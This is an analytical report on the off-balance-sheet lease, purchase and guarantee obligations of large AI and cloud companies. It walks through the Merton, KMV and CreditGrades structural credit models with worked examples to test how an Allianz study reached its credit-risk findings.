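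| Their purchase commitments | $1.57 trillion | $2.66 trillion | Allianz, about $2.6 trillion |
| Their guarantees | $0.14 trillion | $2.8 trillion | Moody's, about $2.8 trillion |
| Obligations of Nvidia and Broadcom | About $0.4 trillion | $3.2 trillion | KBRA, $3.2 trillion |

The last amount is only the difference between KBRA's total and Moody's, so it also includes any differences in method. The Wall Street Journal separately found $2.4 trillion of leases and purchase commitments at the four largest cloud companies. Subtracting Nikkei's figure of $273 billion for Oracle from the $2.66 trillion in the table gives nearly the same amount, $2.39 trillion.

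Nvidia's figure changes quickly. The Next Web reported $119 billion of purchase obligations in July. By 27 August, a headline put the company's off-balance-sheet commitments at $530 billion. 杨's *警示AI信用风险*, a Chinese report on the Moody's count, links to that headline. The two figures may not cover the same items, but a total that includes Nvidia can change by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on when someone calculated it.

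Purchase commitments also account for most of the recent growth. Moody's three categories totaled $1.24 trillion at the end of 2025. By September the total had risen by about $1.56 trillion, including $1.04 trillion in purchase commitments. Alphabet alone may account for about 60 percent of the rise in purchase commitments, since Axios reports that its commitments went from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion in the latest quarter. The comparison assumes that Morgan Stanley and Moody's define these contracts in the same way. Still, orders for chips and memory are among the least debt-like items in the count, so "hidden debt" is a particularly poor name for the part that has grown most.

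### Allianz's two totals

The same arithmetic explains how Allianz could publish both "more than $1 trillion" and $2.6 trillion. Allianz says in its Q&A that most of the $1 trillion consists of data-centre leases and long-term computing or power agreements. Analist.nl describes the $2.6 trillion as leases that have not yet started plus long-term purchase contracts. The smaller figure is therefore close to the leases alone, and the larger one adds roughly $1.5 trillion of purchases.

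Reports differ on whether the $2.6 trillion covers eight companies, as APA-OTS has it, or five, as in the Dutch coverage. Five fits much better, because by Moody's count the leases and purchase commitments of the five hyperscalers already exceed $2.6 trillion. Adding Nvidia brings the sum to about $2.8 trillion with the July figure or $3.2 trillion with the August one, before counting Apple and SpaceX.

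The starting figure also suggests that Allianz Trade's total covers five companies rather than eight. Allianz Trade reports that the obligations grew from $573 billion in mid-2025 to $2.66 trillion a year later. KBRA had already found $575 billion at seven companies at the end of 2024, so if the $573 billion covered eight companies, the obligations would have barely changed in six months, during a construction boom. The growth is more plausible for five companies. Their obligations would have roughly doubled every six months, reaching $1.19 trillion at the end of 2025, based on Moody's figures for leases and purchase commitments, and $2.66 trillion by the following summer.

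The Austrian release therefore almost certainly names the wrong companies. This matters to anyone who lends to Apple or SpaceX, because the $2.6 trillion probably includes none of their contracts.

### What the 150 percent counts

Allianz finds that off-balance-sheet obligations raise the debt burden by nearly 150 percent on average across companies. An average of the companies' percentage increases can differ a lot from the percentage increase for the group as a whole.

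| | Recognised debt | Leases not yet commenced | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $100 billion | $50 billion | 50 percent |
| Company B | $10 billion | $25 billion | 250 percent |
| Average of the two percentages | | | 150 percent |
| Both companies together | $110 billion | $75 billion | 68 percent |

Company B has little debt, so even a modest amount of rent adds a very large percentage to it, and the average gives that percentage as much weight as Company A's. A lender who held both companies' bonds in proportion to their debt would be exposed to the group increase of 68 percent. The average can also be lower than the group figure if the companies with the most debt have the largest percentage increases.

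Allianz's average increase of 150 percent in debt burden also combines two groups of companies with very different increases. Allianz reports that the debt burdens of Microsoft and Meta roughly quadruple, an increase of about 300 percent each. For all eight companies to average 150 percent, the other six must average about 100 percent.

The summary refers to "recognizing leases – equivalent to 150% of debt" and does not mention purchase commitments, which suggests that the calculation leaves them out. Meta's accounts can be used to test this reading. At the end of June, Meta had $279 billion of leases not yet commenced, which would quadruple a recognised debt of about $93 billion. If the study had also added Meta's $349 billion of non-cancelable contracts, Meta would have needed recognised debt of about $209 billion for the burden to quadruple. Nikkei said the hidden amount was nearly three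 times everything it counted as debt on Meta's balance sheet, which implies a balance-sheet total of only a little over $140 billion. Meta would have had to borrow an extraordinary amount in one quarter to close that gap.

Microsoft's figures also look reasonable on the same reading. Its leases not yet commenced rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, according to 9fin. Adding the $329.1 billion to its recognised debt of about $110 billion would quadruple that debt.

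The 150 percent thus almost certainly comes from leases alone, or from leases and very little else. If so, the study's models test the effect of well under half of the headline $2.6 trillion. APA-OTS places the two figures side by side and says that the 150 percent reflects the obligations "in full", which could lead readers to connect them wrongly. For lenders who think purchase commitments deserve some weight, the modelled fall in credit quality is incomplete. A lender worried mainly about long-term debt can largely ignore the $2.6 trillion and look at the leases.

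### Which recognised debt to compare them with

Any claim that hidden debt exceeds reported debt also depends on how reported debt is measured. Nikkei's comparison uses $1.35 trillion of reported debt for five companies, and Morales (2026), in *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, puts hidden debt at 122 percent of that amount. Morgan Stanley found only $770 billion of debt and leases on the balance sheets of seven companies, including the same five. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expected the debt of the seven largest AI firms to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026.

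Nikkei's figure of $1.65 trillion is more than twice Morgan Stanley's $770 billion, even though Morgan Stanley's covers two more companies. This is probably because Nikkei counts all liabilities, including unpaid bills, taxes and money that customers have paid in advance. Companies owe these sums but did not borrow them, and counting them makes the off-balance-sheet obligations look smaller by comparison. The distinction could easily have been lost in translation, because the usual Japanese accounting word for liabilities also means debt.

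Moody's uses its own adjusted debt figure, which includes leases. It calculated that the $662 billion of leases at the end of 2025 equalled 113 percent of adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. It also warned that debt would rise by less than this ratio suggests, because the $662 billion is undiscounted future rent and the amount eventually added to debt will be discounted.

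### Whether long-term debt really rose 86 percent

The study's other headline figure, 86 percent, concerns borrowing that has already happened. Allianz Trade applies it to "total long-term debt", so the companies with the most debt affect it most, which is not true of the 150 percent average.

Long-term debt normally means bonds and loans due in more than a year. The companies' balance sheets for mid-2025 show about $85 billion for Oracle, $82 billion for Apple, $51 billion for Amazon, $40 billion for Microsoft, $29 billion for Meta, $24 billion for Alphabet and $8 billion for Nvidia. The total, excluding SpaceX, is roughly $320 billion. An 86 percent rise would add about $275 billion and bring it to around $595 billion.

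Bond sales were large enough for this. Ma cites S&P Global's count of $225 billion in bonds sold by hyperscalers and "related entities" such as Nvidia in 2026 through midyear. In the second half of 2025, Meta sold $30 billion, Alphabet $25 billion and Oracle $18 billion, according to IESE Insight. Together these sales come to $298 billion. Some of the money repaid older bonds, and S&P's "related entities" may include borrowers outside the study, but the 2025 figures leave out Amazon. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) gives $255 billion for five companies by early June, which is less useful here because it combines bonds with new shares.

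In the Reuters report, Murugaboopathy puts the five hyperscalers' recognised lease liabilities at roughly $285 billion. Subtracting these from Morgan Stanley's figure of $770 billion for debt outstanding leaves $485 billion of bonds and loans, which is $110 billion less than $595 billion. Morgan Stanley's group includes Broadcom, whereas Allianz's includes Apple and SpaceX instead, which explains part of the difference but perhaps not all of it. Allianz may also count some leases as long-term debt, as certain data services do. The 86 percent figure is therefore plausible, but its second digit is too uncertain for a lender to rely on.

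The increase was uneven across the companies. Apple and Microsoft together had $122 billion of the debt in mid-2025. If theirs stayed flat, the other five companies' debt would have had to rise 140 percent, from $197 billion to about $472 billion. Judging by the list of bond sales, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and Amazon were the main borrowers, so a typical hyperscaler's debt grew faster than the combined 86 percent.

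SpaceX is the hardest of the eight to check because it was still a private company in mid-2025, but it cannot have much effect on the result. Even if its long-term debt went from zero to $30 billion, the other seven companies' debt would still have to rise about 77 percent for the total to rise 86 percent. SpaceX would matter far more if Allianz had averaged the eight companies' growth rates, since debt that starts near zero can grow by thousands of percent.

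### Choosing what to count

All the totals above $1 trillion are sums of face values, and the Fed notes that such undiscounted figures are "not directly comparable" with debt. US data-centre leases have traditionally run for 10 to 15 years, according to Moody's. If companies pay $1.09 trillion in equal yearly amounts over that term, discounted at 5 percent, the liability when the leases begin is between $750 billion and $840 billion. If Allianz used undiscounted rent, the same correction would cut its 150 percent figure to about 105 to 115 percent.

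The official lease figures can also be too low, because they leave out renewals that are not "reasonably certain", which Moody's takes to mean more than 70 percent certain. The main equipment in a data centre lasts four to six years, so renewing the lease also means deciding to buy new hardware, and few companies can be that sure so far ahead. At Hyperion, the $12.3 billion that Meta counts for four years would become about $62 billion over the full 20 years at the same rent. A lender should add most of the difference if it expects Meta to stay, or look at the guarantee instead if it expects Meta to leave.

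Cancellation matters more for purchases. Axios cautions that it is unclear when, or even whether, the companies will spend the full amount, because they could in theory renegotiate the contracts. Moody's also does not expect every commitment to turn into a payment. Maximum guarantees are even further from expected cost, since a company pays only if the deal goes wrong, and rarely the whole sum. KBRA sensibly recommends analysing debt-like obligations, operating commitments and contingent support separately, which is not possible with a single total.

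The table below uses Meta's accounts for September 2026 to show how much these choices change the total. The $28 billion Hyperion guarantee is the March figure. The one-quarter weight for purchase contracts is arbitrary, and the last row assumes equal rent payments over 15 years, discounted at 5 percent.

| Method | Meta's off-balance-sheet obligations |
|---|---|
| Leases, non-cancelable contracts and the Hyperion guarantee, all in full | $838 billion |
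| Leases and non-cancelable contracts in full | $810 billion |
| Leases in full and a quarter of the contracts | $469 billion |
| Leases in full | $356 billion |
| Leases, discounted | $246 billion |

The best starting point for a debt ratio is discounted lease payments, plus an allowance for renewals the company is likely to take up. Purchase commitments belong mainly in a forecast of free cash flow, where their due dates matter more than their total. Adding some of them to debt is reasonable if the company would have to borrow to pay for them.

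All the published totals are out of date. Even the Fed's November report includes obligations only through the second quarter. Between June and September, Meta's leases and non-cancelable contracts rose from $628 billion to $810 billion. If the other four hyperscalers' obligations had stayed the same, that increase would raise Moody's total from $2.8 trillion to almost $3 trillion.

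## Turning debt and share prices into a measure of default risk

Whether a debt of $250 billion would ruin a company depends on how much the business is worth and how far that value could fall before the debt is due. Structural credit models combine these factors with the size of the debt into a single measure of default risk. Allianz Trade uses three such models: the original by the economist Robert Merton, a version inspired by the one the firm KMV sold to banks, and CreditGrades, which three banks and the risk-software firm RiskMetrics published in 2002. All three take debt from the company's accounts and nearly everything else from its share price.

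### Merton's model

Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, considered a company with shares and one debt, due in a single payment on a fixed date. On that date the shareholders either repay the lenders and keep the rest or, if the assets are worth less than the debt, leave the assets to the lenders. The shares therefore pay off like a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. Here it is the right to buy the company's assets for the amount of the debt.

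Lenders hold the other side of this option. *Portfolio Management of Default Risk*, a paper written for KMV (Kealhofer and Bohn, 1993), explains that a lender in effect buys debt that cannot default and sells the borrower a put option, the right to hand over the assets instead of repaying the debt. The credit spread is the lender's fee for that put.

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for option prices in 1973, so Merton could put a value on the shares:

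Value of shares = V × N(d₁) − D × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

V is the market value of the assets, D is the debt, T is the number of years until it is due, and r is the risk-free interest rate. N(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, so N(0) is one half. The other two terms are:

d₂ = (ln(V/D) + (r − σ²/2) × T) / (σ√T)

d₁ = d₂ + σ√T

The symbol σ is the asset volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. The term d₂ is the distance to default, and the chance of default is N(−d₂). Subtracting the value of the shares from V gives the value of the debt, B. The spread depends on how far B falls short of the price of a risk-free promise to pay the same sum:

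Spread = −(1/T) × ln(B / (D × e^(−rT)))

In these formulas, investors' opinions of the company's prospects affect the result only through the share price. Two investors who disagree completely about AI should still agree on the spread if they agree on V and σ.

Merton also assumed that, until the debt is due, the company issues no new debt of equal or higher rank, pays no dividends and buys back no shares. The big technology companies do not come close to meeting this condition, so the model measures only the risk of the debt they have now.

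### Working back from the share price

Traders adopted the option formula within two years, but the debt model took much longer to become widely used in practice, according to *Model Mind* (2025), a profile of Merton. One obstacle is that nobody can observe V or σ, because the stock market prices the shares and not the whole company.

The solution is to run the model backwards. The value and volatility of the shares are both observable, and a second equation links the two volatilities:

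Share volatility = N(d₁) × (V / value of shares) × σ

That makes two equations with two unknowns. Jessen and Lando (2015), in *Robustness of Distance-to-Default*, use a common alternative to solving them together. They guess the asset volatility, σ, use it to convert each day's share value into an asset value, and measure the volatility of the resulting series. This gives them a better guess, and they repeat the steps until σ settles, usually after a few rounds.

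Solving the equations makes almost no difference for a company with little debt, because V is close to the value of the shares plus the debt. It may not help much for other companies either. In *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, Bharath and Shumway (2008) tested a shortcut that keeps the form of Merton's formula but doesn't require solving the equations, and it forecast defaults slightly better than the full model.

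### A worked example

A hypothetical company has shares worth $2,000 billion and $100 billion of debt due in five years. Its asset volatility is 30 percent and the interest rate is 4 percent. The shortcut of adding the debt to the value of the shares puts its assets at $2,100 billion.

- The cushion is ln(2,100/100) = 3.045.
- The growth term is (0.04 − 0.045) × 5 = −0.025.
- One standard deviation over five years is 0.30 × √5 = 0.671.
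- The distance to default is (3.045 − 0.025) / 0.671 = 4.50.

Solving Merton's equations exactly gives assets of $2,082 billion, because the debt, which is due in five years, is worth only about $82 billion today. The distance to default becomes 4.49.

Now the lender counts $150 billion of leases as debt, which raises the company's debt to $250 billion. Its assets rise by the same amount, to $2,250 billion, because it will get the use of the buildings. The cushion shrinks to ln(9) = 2.197, and the distance to default falls to (2.197 − 0.025) / 0.671 = 3.24.

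Finally, asset volatility rises to 40 percent. The growth term becomes (0.04 − 0.08) × 5 = −0.2, one standard deviation becomes 0.894, and the distance falls to (2.197 − 0.2) / 0.894 = 2.23.

In this last case, a risk-free promise of $250 billion in five years is worth 250 × e^(−0.2) = $204.7 billion today. The lenders' put is worth 204.7 × N(−2.23) − 2,250 × N(−3.13), or about $0.63 billion. The debt is worth the difference, about $204.1 billion, so the spread is 0.062 percent a year, or 6.2 basis points.

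| | Assets | Debt | Asset volatility | Distance to default | Chance of default within five years | Spread in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported debt only | $2,100 billion | $100 billion | 30 percent | 4.50 | 0.0003 percent | 0.0008 |
| Leases added | $2,250 billion | $250 billion | 30 percent | 3.24 | 0.06 percent | 0.18 |
| Leases added, volatility higher | $2,250 billion | $250 billion | 40 percent | 2.23 | 1.28 percent | 6.2 |

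These probabilities are meant for pricing, so they assume the assets grow only at the risk-free rate. A forecast of real defaults would use the growth investors expect. If that were 8 percent a year, the default probability in the last row would be 0.7 percent.

### Why quality can worsen while the spread barely moves

Adding the leases makes default about 180 times as likely and the modelled spread more than 200 times as wide, but the wider spread is still only $18 a year on a $1 million bond. A large multiple of a modelled spread is therefore almost meaningless without the starting level. The tail of a bell curve is so thin at four standard deviations that a company can lose more than one standard deviation of safety before the loss shows up in a price. A model-based rating reflects the loss much sooner because it depends on how the company compares with others, and a company 3.2 standard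 deviations from default is plainly weaker than one at 4.5.

Volatility reduces the distance to default more than debt does because of its place in the formula. Debt enters through a logarithm, so multiplying it by two and a half takes only 0.85 off a cushion of about 3. Volatility divides the whole cushion. If the company's shares lost half their value, or $1,000 billion, after it had added the leases, and asset volatility stayed at 30 percent, the distance to default would be 2.36. If the shares held their value but volatility rose to 40 percent, it would be slightly lower, at 2.23. In a real crash, the shares would probably fall and volatility rise at the same time.

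The number of years until the debt is due, T, affects the measure through the same term, σ√T. The table below still includes the leases and varies only T.

| Years until due | Distance at 30 percent volatility | Spread in basis points | Distance at 40 percent volatility | Spread in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | Almost zero | 5.4 | Almost zero |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3 | 1.4 | 30 |

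On these figures, the leases and the volatility matter a lot to someone who lends to the company for ten years, but not to someone who lends for one. A distance to default is also meaningless without its time horizon. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Default Risk Among Australian Listed Corporations* (2015) reports that the median one-year distance among Australian listed companies fell to about 2.5 during the 2008 crisis. The comparable figure for the invented company is its one-year distance, which is 5.4 even in its worst case.

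### KMV's default point and its record of defaults

In Merton's model, a company has one debt with one due date, but real companies owe money on hundreds of dates. Vasicek (1984) argued in *Credit Valuation*, the paper on which KMV built its business, that only the debts falling due can bankrupt a company. A company whose assets are worth less than a debt due in ten years can keep operating for now. Vasicek concluded that, for a short-term lender, "long-term debt is as good as capital". By that reasoning, a lease that begins in 2029 adds nothing to the risk of default in 2027.

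KMV later settled on a compromise. Moody's, which now owns the model, sets the default point at roughly all short-term liabilities plus half of long-term liabilities, though the exact definition varies by industry. If $10 billion of the invented company's debt is due within a year and $90 billion later, its default point is $55 billion. The leases raise it by $75 billion, to $130 billion. The one-half share is a rule of thumb that wasn't designed for data-centre leases.

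The other change is to the last step, where Merton reads the chance of default off a bell curve. KMV instead looked up how often companies at a given distance from default had defaulted. Kealhofer and Bohn illustrate the need for this with a company that has assets worth $150 million, with a standard deviation of $25 million, and $75 million of debt due in a year. The company is three standard deviations from default, and they put its chance of default at 0.3 percent. But that is the chance of a move that large in either direction on a normal curve. The chance of a fall that large is 0.13 percent, and the lognormal curve they say they are using gives about 0.003 percent. The discrepancy, if anything, supports their argument that the shape of the curve has to be measured, since the three figures differ by up to a factor of 100.

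The default records are proprietary, however, so the Reserve Bank of Australia adopted KMV's half-weight for long-term liabilities but had to use the normal curve instead of the records. Allianz presumably calls its version "KMV-inspired" for a similar reason. Even the full records would offer limited help here, because no company worth $2 trillion has ever defaulted, and any estimate for one relies on the history of much smaller businesses.

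Kealhofer and Bohn's example also uses a simpler measure of distance than Merton's, dividing the gap in dollars by the standard deviation in dollars. The result can never exceed 1/σ, which is 3.33 at a volatility of 30 percent, and a company with little debt scores close to that limit. The invented company scores 3.25 over one year without the leases and 3.14 with them. If volatility rises to 40 percent, the score with the leases falls to 2.36. For a technology company with this little debt, the measure depends almost entirely on volatility, so a lender would learn very little from it about the effect of the leases.

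### CreditGrades and the uncertain barrier

In Merton's model, default can happen only on the debt's due date, and everyone knows the level of assets that triggers it. *CreditGrades Technical Document* (Finger, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2002) changed both assumptions. In its model, a company defaults as soon as its assets touch a barrier, and nobody knows exactly where the barrier is until that happens.

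Finger and colleagues made the default barrier uncertain because earlier models gave short-term spreads that were far too low. If assets move smoothly and the barrier is known, assets that are well above it today cannot fall to it by next month. If the barrier is uncertain, the company may be closer to it than it looks. Finger and colleagues argue that the barrier is uncertain because outsiders cannot know a company's exact leverage until it defaults. Lenders have much the same problem when they try to work out a company's off-balance-sheet obligations.

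The barrier is L × D, the debt multiplied by the fraction that lenders recover in a default. From about 300 US companies that defaulted between 1987 and 1997, the model takes an average L of 0.5 and a standard deviation, λ, of 0.3. The chance of surviving for t years is:

N(−A/2 + ln(d)/A) − d × N(−A/2 − ln(d)/A)

Here d = e^(λ²) × (S + LD)/(LD), A² = σ²t + λ², and S is the value of the shares. The asset volatility is the share volatility multiplied by S/(S + LD), so it can be calculated directly.

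For a company with assets worth twice the barrier and a volatility of 25 percent, increasing λ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the chance of default within a year from about 1.3 percent to 6.6 percent. For the invented company with its leases included, the uncertain barrier makes default within a year more than a hundred times as likely as in Merton's model, but the chance is still below one in ten billion. The uncertain barrier, which sets CreditGrades apart, therefore adds very little to the estimated default risk of companies this strong.

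Over five years, CreditGrades gives lower chances of default than Merton's model because its barrier is only half the debt. Its figures are 0.03 percent with the leases included and 0.76 percent with both the leases and the higher volatility. In the second case its spread is still higher, at about 9 basis points against Merton's 6, if lenders lose 60 percent of their money in a default. In Merton's model they lose only 24 percent on average, because assets that fall below the debt rarely fall far below it and bankruptcy costs nothing.

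### Choices that change the answer

A modeller has to decide whether a commitment adds an asset as well as a debt. Under Vasicek's rule, a loan raises the company's assets by the amount it receives. A lease brings in no cash but gives the company the use of a building. If the modeller counts $150 billion of leases as debt but adds no asset, the invented company's distance to default is 3.14 instead of 3.24. The difference is small because the company is so large.

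Leaving the asset out also conflicts with the share price. Investors can read about the leases in the notes, so the shares' $2,000 billion market value should already reflect both the rent and the value of the buildings. A modeller who adds that market value to the debt has therefore already counted the asset. Removing it amounts to predicting that the shares will fall by $150 billion. It is reasonable to test that scenario, but a modeller who assumes it should say so.

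The same logic creates a bigger problem with volatility. Before the leases are counted, an asset volatility of 30 percent corresponds to a share volatility of 31.5 percent. Counting the leases does not change how much the shares moved last year. If the modeller keeps the observed 31.5 percent, the asset volatility falls to 28 percent and the distance to default is 3.52. The example arrives at 3.24 by assuming that the leases will make the shares more volatile than they have been. That assumption is sensible when the leases have barely started, but it accounts for more than a fifth of the measured fall in the distance to default.

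The result also depends on the period used to measure volatility. Finger and colleagues tested several periods against 6,194 CDS quotes from 2000 and 2001 on 122 US companies. Estimates from the last 750 or 1,000 trading days matched the market best, and estimates that relied on very recent data did badly. The method still slightly underestimated volatility for the highest-rated companies. A modeller will understate a technology company's risk by using one calm year and overstate it by using a single bad quarter.

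CreditGrades counts bonds, loans, capital leases and pension shortfalls as debt, but not unpaid bills to suppliers. It also recommends adjusting the accounts for recent events that market prices already reflect. These rules favour including signed leases and leaving out most chip orders.

The horizon should match the length of the loan being judged. But Merton's model assumes that the company takes on no new debt during that time, which is less realistic over a longer horizon, so the results become less reliable.

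Vasicek held that it is "not essential" to check whether a company has the cash to pay its debts, because a company with valuable assets can always sell some, issue shares or borrow more. That is usually true of a company worth $2 trillion, but the assumption is especially questionable for companies that are spending most of their cash on construction. It would be least true after a collapse in AI shares, when the company needed the money and there were few buyers for half-built data centres.

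### Spreads that come out too low

Even in the worst version of the example, the invented company's spread is 6 basis points, while real CDS fees for the study's companies average about 50. Economists have long known about this gap, which they call the credit spread puzzle. Research reviewed in *Explaining the Level of Credit Spreads* found that later models based on Merton's typically explained only 20 to 30 percent of the spreads on investment-grade bonds.

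The puzzle also appears outside the US. In *The Global Credit Spread Puzzle*, Huang, Nozawa and Shi (2025) used bonds from eight countries to test a model by Fischer Black and John Cox in which default can happen at any time. They ran 72 tests, using three estimates of the default barrier for each of 24 groups of investment-grade bonds, sorted by country and rating. The model's spreads were too low in 67 tests when measured against government bonds, and significantly too low in 53 when measured against interest-rate swaps, a benchmark that many researchers prefer.

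Feldhütter and Schaefer (2018) disagree in *The Myth of the Credit Spread Puzzle*. They found that the same model matches investment-grade spreads well once the historical default rates behind it are estimated more precisely. Bai, Goldstein and Yang (2020) replied in *Is the credit spread puzzle a myth?* that the result reverses if debt goes into the model at market value, as the theory requires, instead of at book value. The dispute concerns average spreads of US bonds measured against swaps. Even if Feldhütter and Schaefer are right, their result would not help much with companies whose modelled spread is close to zero.

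Researchers have tried several repairs:

- **Jumps.** Asset values can fall suddenly, so a company far from default today may not be far from it tomorrow. Bai and colleagues find that investors must demand a large premium for this risk if the model is to fit.
- **Changing volatility.** Letting volatility vary does little by itself. *Time‐Varying Asset Volatility and the Credit Spread Puzzle* finds that most of the effect comes from the extra return investors want for bearing the risk that it rises.
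- **Illiquidity.** When Huang and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of selling a bond, the number of groups with spreads significantly too low against swaps fell from 17 to 6 out of 24.
- **Fitting to the market.** Moody's, in *Credit Risk Insights*, sets the model's parameters so that modelled spreads match market spreads on average.

Adjusting the model to match market spreads on average gives the most realistic numbers, but a lender cannot then use it to test whether the whole market is too generous to borrowers. The lender can use it only to judge whether one bond is cheap compared with another. An unadjusted model produces spreads that are independent of bond prices, but they are so low for safe companies that almost any market spread looks ample by comparison.

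The models are much better at ranking companies by risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia's version estimated an average default probability of about 12 percent for companies in the year before they failed, against 1.5 percent for other companies. Jessen and Lando simulated companies that broke Merton's assumptions in different ways and found that distance to default still ranked them well in most cases. It did worse when asset values could make large, rare jumps or when volatility changed over time, because a calm period could then make a risky company look safe. Both conditions could plausibly apply to a business that depends on AI demand.

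Jessen and Lando also considered a company with one steady business and one volatile one. In theory, the steady business alone could cover the debt, leaving no chance of default, while the company's distance to default still suggests some risk. They found this error small for realistic figures, but it is still a reason to look at Meta's advertising income separately before accepting a poor score that comes from swings in the value of its AI projects.

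### Why shareholders and lenders see AI spending differently

By May 2026, the hyperscalers' shares had outperformed the wider US market that quarter, while their bonds had done worse than other investment-grade bonds. Karoui (2026), in *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?*, used Merton's model to explain the split. Karoui works at Pimco, whose funds lent the most to Hyperion. A debt-funded bet on AI with uncertain results makes the shareholders' call option more valuable and the put option that lenders have in effect sold more dangerous to them. The bet may raise the value of the assets, but it also raises the debt that the assets have to cover. Economists call it asset substitution when shareholders make a business riskier after lenders have agreed terms.

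If the invented company's volatility rises from 30 to 40 percent while its asset value stays the same, about $0.6 billion of value passes from lenders to shareholders. The lenders lose 0.3 percent of the value of their debt, and the value of the shares rises 0.03 percent. If the company had the same $250 billion of debt but only $300 billion of assets, the same rise in volatility would transfer $18 billion, about a tenth of the debt's value. Asset substitution is therefore a serious danger at heavily indebted companies, but it can hardly be why shareholders of the richest companies like AI spending. Those shareholders expect the spending to make the assets worth more.

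Karoui's argument is better at explaining why lenders do not share the enthusiasm. However much AI spending added to the value of the hypothetical company, its lenders could gain at most $0.63 billion, the full value of the put they have sold. Karoui expects shares and bonds to keep diverging until the companies' borrowing shows signs of levelling off.

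## Testing the study's results for the eight companies

Allianz gives two sets of results, one for recognised debt and one that adds off-balance-sheet obligations. On recognised debt, most of the eight companies look about as safe as their ratings suggest. Adding the obligations lowers the average company's modelled grade by one or two rating categories but raises its modelled spread by only about 10 basis points. A lender who judges by the grade will therefore be much more worried than one who judges by the spread.

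### Recognised debt

The eight companies' market leverage ranges from 0.2 to 6.8 percent, which Allianz Trade considers broadly consistent with ratings from Aaa to A. The lowest figure is probably Nvidia's, because the company had $8 billion of long-term debt in mid-2025 and its shares were worth more than $4 trillion soon afterwards. The highest is probably Meta's. If Meta's recognised debt is about $93 billion, as its leases imply, leverage of 6.8 percent would mean the whole company was worth about $1.37 trillion.

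Three companies look weaker in the models than in their formal ratings: Meta because of its leverage, and Oracle and SpaceX because of their volatile share prices. The models' results match the agencies' ratings for the other five. Allianz Trade calls this "most names", but five out of eight is a narrow majority, and the exceptions include Meta and Oracle, two of the group's main borrowers.

Bond investors are wary of the same three companies. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis*, which uses data to April 2026, found that Oracle and Meta were the only hyperscalers whose bonds paid a wider spread than its global investment-grade index. SpaceX's bonds trade at spreads more typical of a BBB- borrower, close to two notches below their actual rating, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *SpaceX*. This is good evidence that the models identify the right companies, but it also means that investors had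 already noticed them.

Oracle's leverage is hard to reconcile with the published range. The company had about $85 billion of long-term debt in mid-2025 and has borrowed more since. For $85 billion to be 6.8 percent of the total, Oracle would have to be worth $1.25 trillion. Its shares were worth a little under $1 trillion at their peak in September 2025 and less than $600 billion at the end of that year. At the year-end value, its leverage would be about 13 percent even without the new debt. Either the shares roughly doubled in value in the first half of 2026, or the study leaves out some of the debt on Oracle's balance sheet. A lender to Oracle should calculate the ratio from the accounts. If it is well above 6.8 percent, Oracle's poor score comes from debt as well as volatility.

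### What a "notch" means in the study

With the obligations added, Microsoft falls from Aaa to A and Meta from Baa to Ba. The study's "notches" must therefore be whole rating categories, so its average fall of one to two notches equals about three to six notches on the agencies' finer scale.

Instead of "notches", the German press releases use "Ratingstufen" (rating steps), which could also mean either single notches or whole rating categories. They also differ on how many companies the fall applies to. The parent group's Q&A gives one to two as the average for all eight, while Allianz Trade's German release says "up to two". A fall of two notches would take Microsoft from Aaa to Aa2, which few lenders would care about, while a fall of two categories would give it the same grade as many ordinary industrial companies.

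Microsoft falls two categories and Meta one, although the debt of both roughly quadruples, probably because Microsoft's value is steadier. The leverage and distances below are rough estimates that assume Microsoft's shares are worth $3 trillion and asset volatility is 25 percent at Microsoft and 35 percent at Meta.

| | Market leverage | Distance to default over five years | Allianz's modelled category |
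|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, recognised debt | 3.5 percent | 6.1 | Aaa |
| Microsoft, obligations added | 13 percent | 3.8 | A |
| Meta, recognised debt | 6.8 percent | 3.3 | Baa |
| Meta, obligations added | 23 percent | 1.8 | Ba |

The added debt reduces Microsoft's and Meta's cushions by similar amounts, but the model divides the cushion by volatility, so Microsoft, which is less volatile, loses 2.3 standard deviations while Meta loses 1.5. Microsoft with all its leases counted still looks safer than Meta with none counted, and Allianz's categories also rank Microsoft as safer. Meta's smaller fall is more serious for lenders because it crosses the investment-grade line.

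### Ranking among US companies

Allianz also ranks the eight against other US companies by modelled credit quality. The strongest is at the 97th percentile and the weakest at the 2nd. The average is near the 62nd, which Allianz calls "barely better than a median credit".

That average describes the group poorly, as Allianz Trade partly acknowledges by calling the group bifurcated. It can also mislead an investor who holds bonds from only two or three of the companies. If one company is at 97 and another is at 2, the other six average about 66, and some of those six could be near the top and others near the bottom.

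Structural models are better at ranking companies than at pricing their debt, so the ranks should be among the study's more reliable results. But a fair ranking has to treat every company the same way. Airlines have ordered aircraft years ahead, retailers have signed leases on shops that have not opened, and utilities have long contracts for fuel and power. If Allianz counted such obligations for the eight technology companies but not for the companies it compared them with, the ranks are too low. Allianz complains that the companies are using up their rank on "debt growth, both recognized and hidden", which suggests that the obligations do affect the ranking.

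The 2nd percentile is hard to believe as a measure of ability to pay. A company there would be riskier than 98 percent of US companies, including nearly all of those with junk ratings. The weakest of the eight is presumably Oracle or SpaceX. Both are still investment grade, although 杨 reports that a downgrade in July left Oracle only one step above junk. Volatile share prices probably explain much of the poor rank. SpaceX's rank is especially uncertain because the company was still private in mid-2025. By mid-2026 it had at most a year of share prices, and Finger and colleagues got their best results from three or four years.

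### The stress tests

In the study's severe repricing scenario, shares fall 10 percent, volatility rises ten points and debt grows by half. This adds about 20 basis points to the average modelled spread and reduces the companies' distance to default by two standard deviations.

Merton's formula gives similar results for the hypothetical company in the worked example, which has shares worth $2 trillion, $100 billion of debt and asset volatility of 30 percent. The table treats the rise in volatility as a rise in asset volatility.

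| Change | Distance to default over five years | Spread on ten-year debt, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 0.2 |
| Shares down 10 percent | 4.35 | 0.2 |
| Debt up 50 percent | 3.93 | 0.7 |
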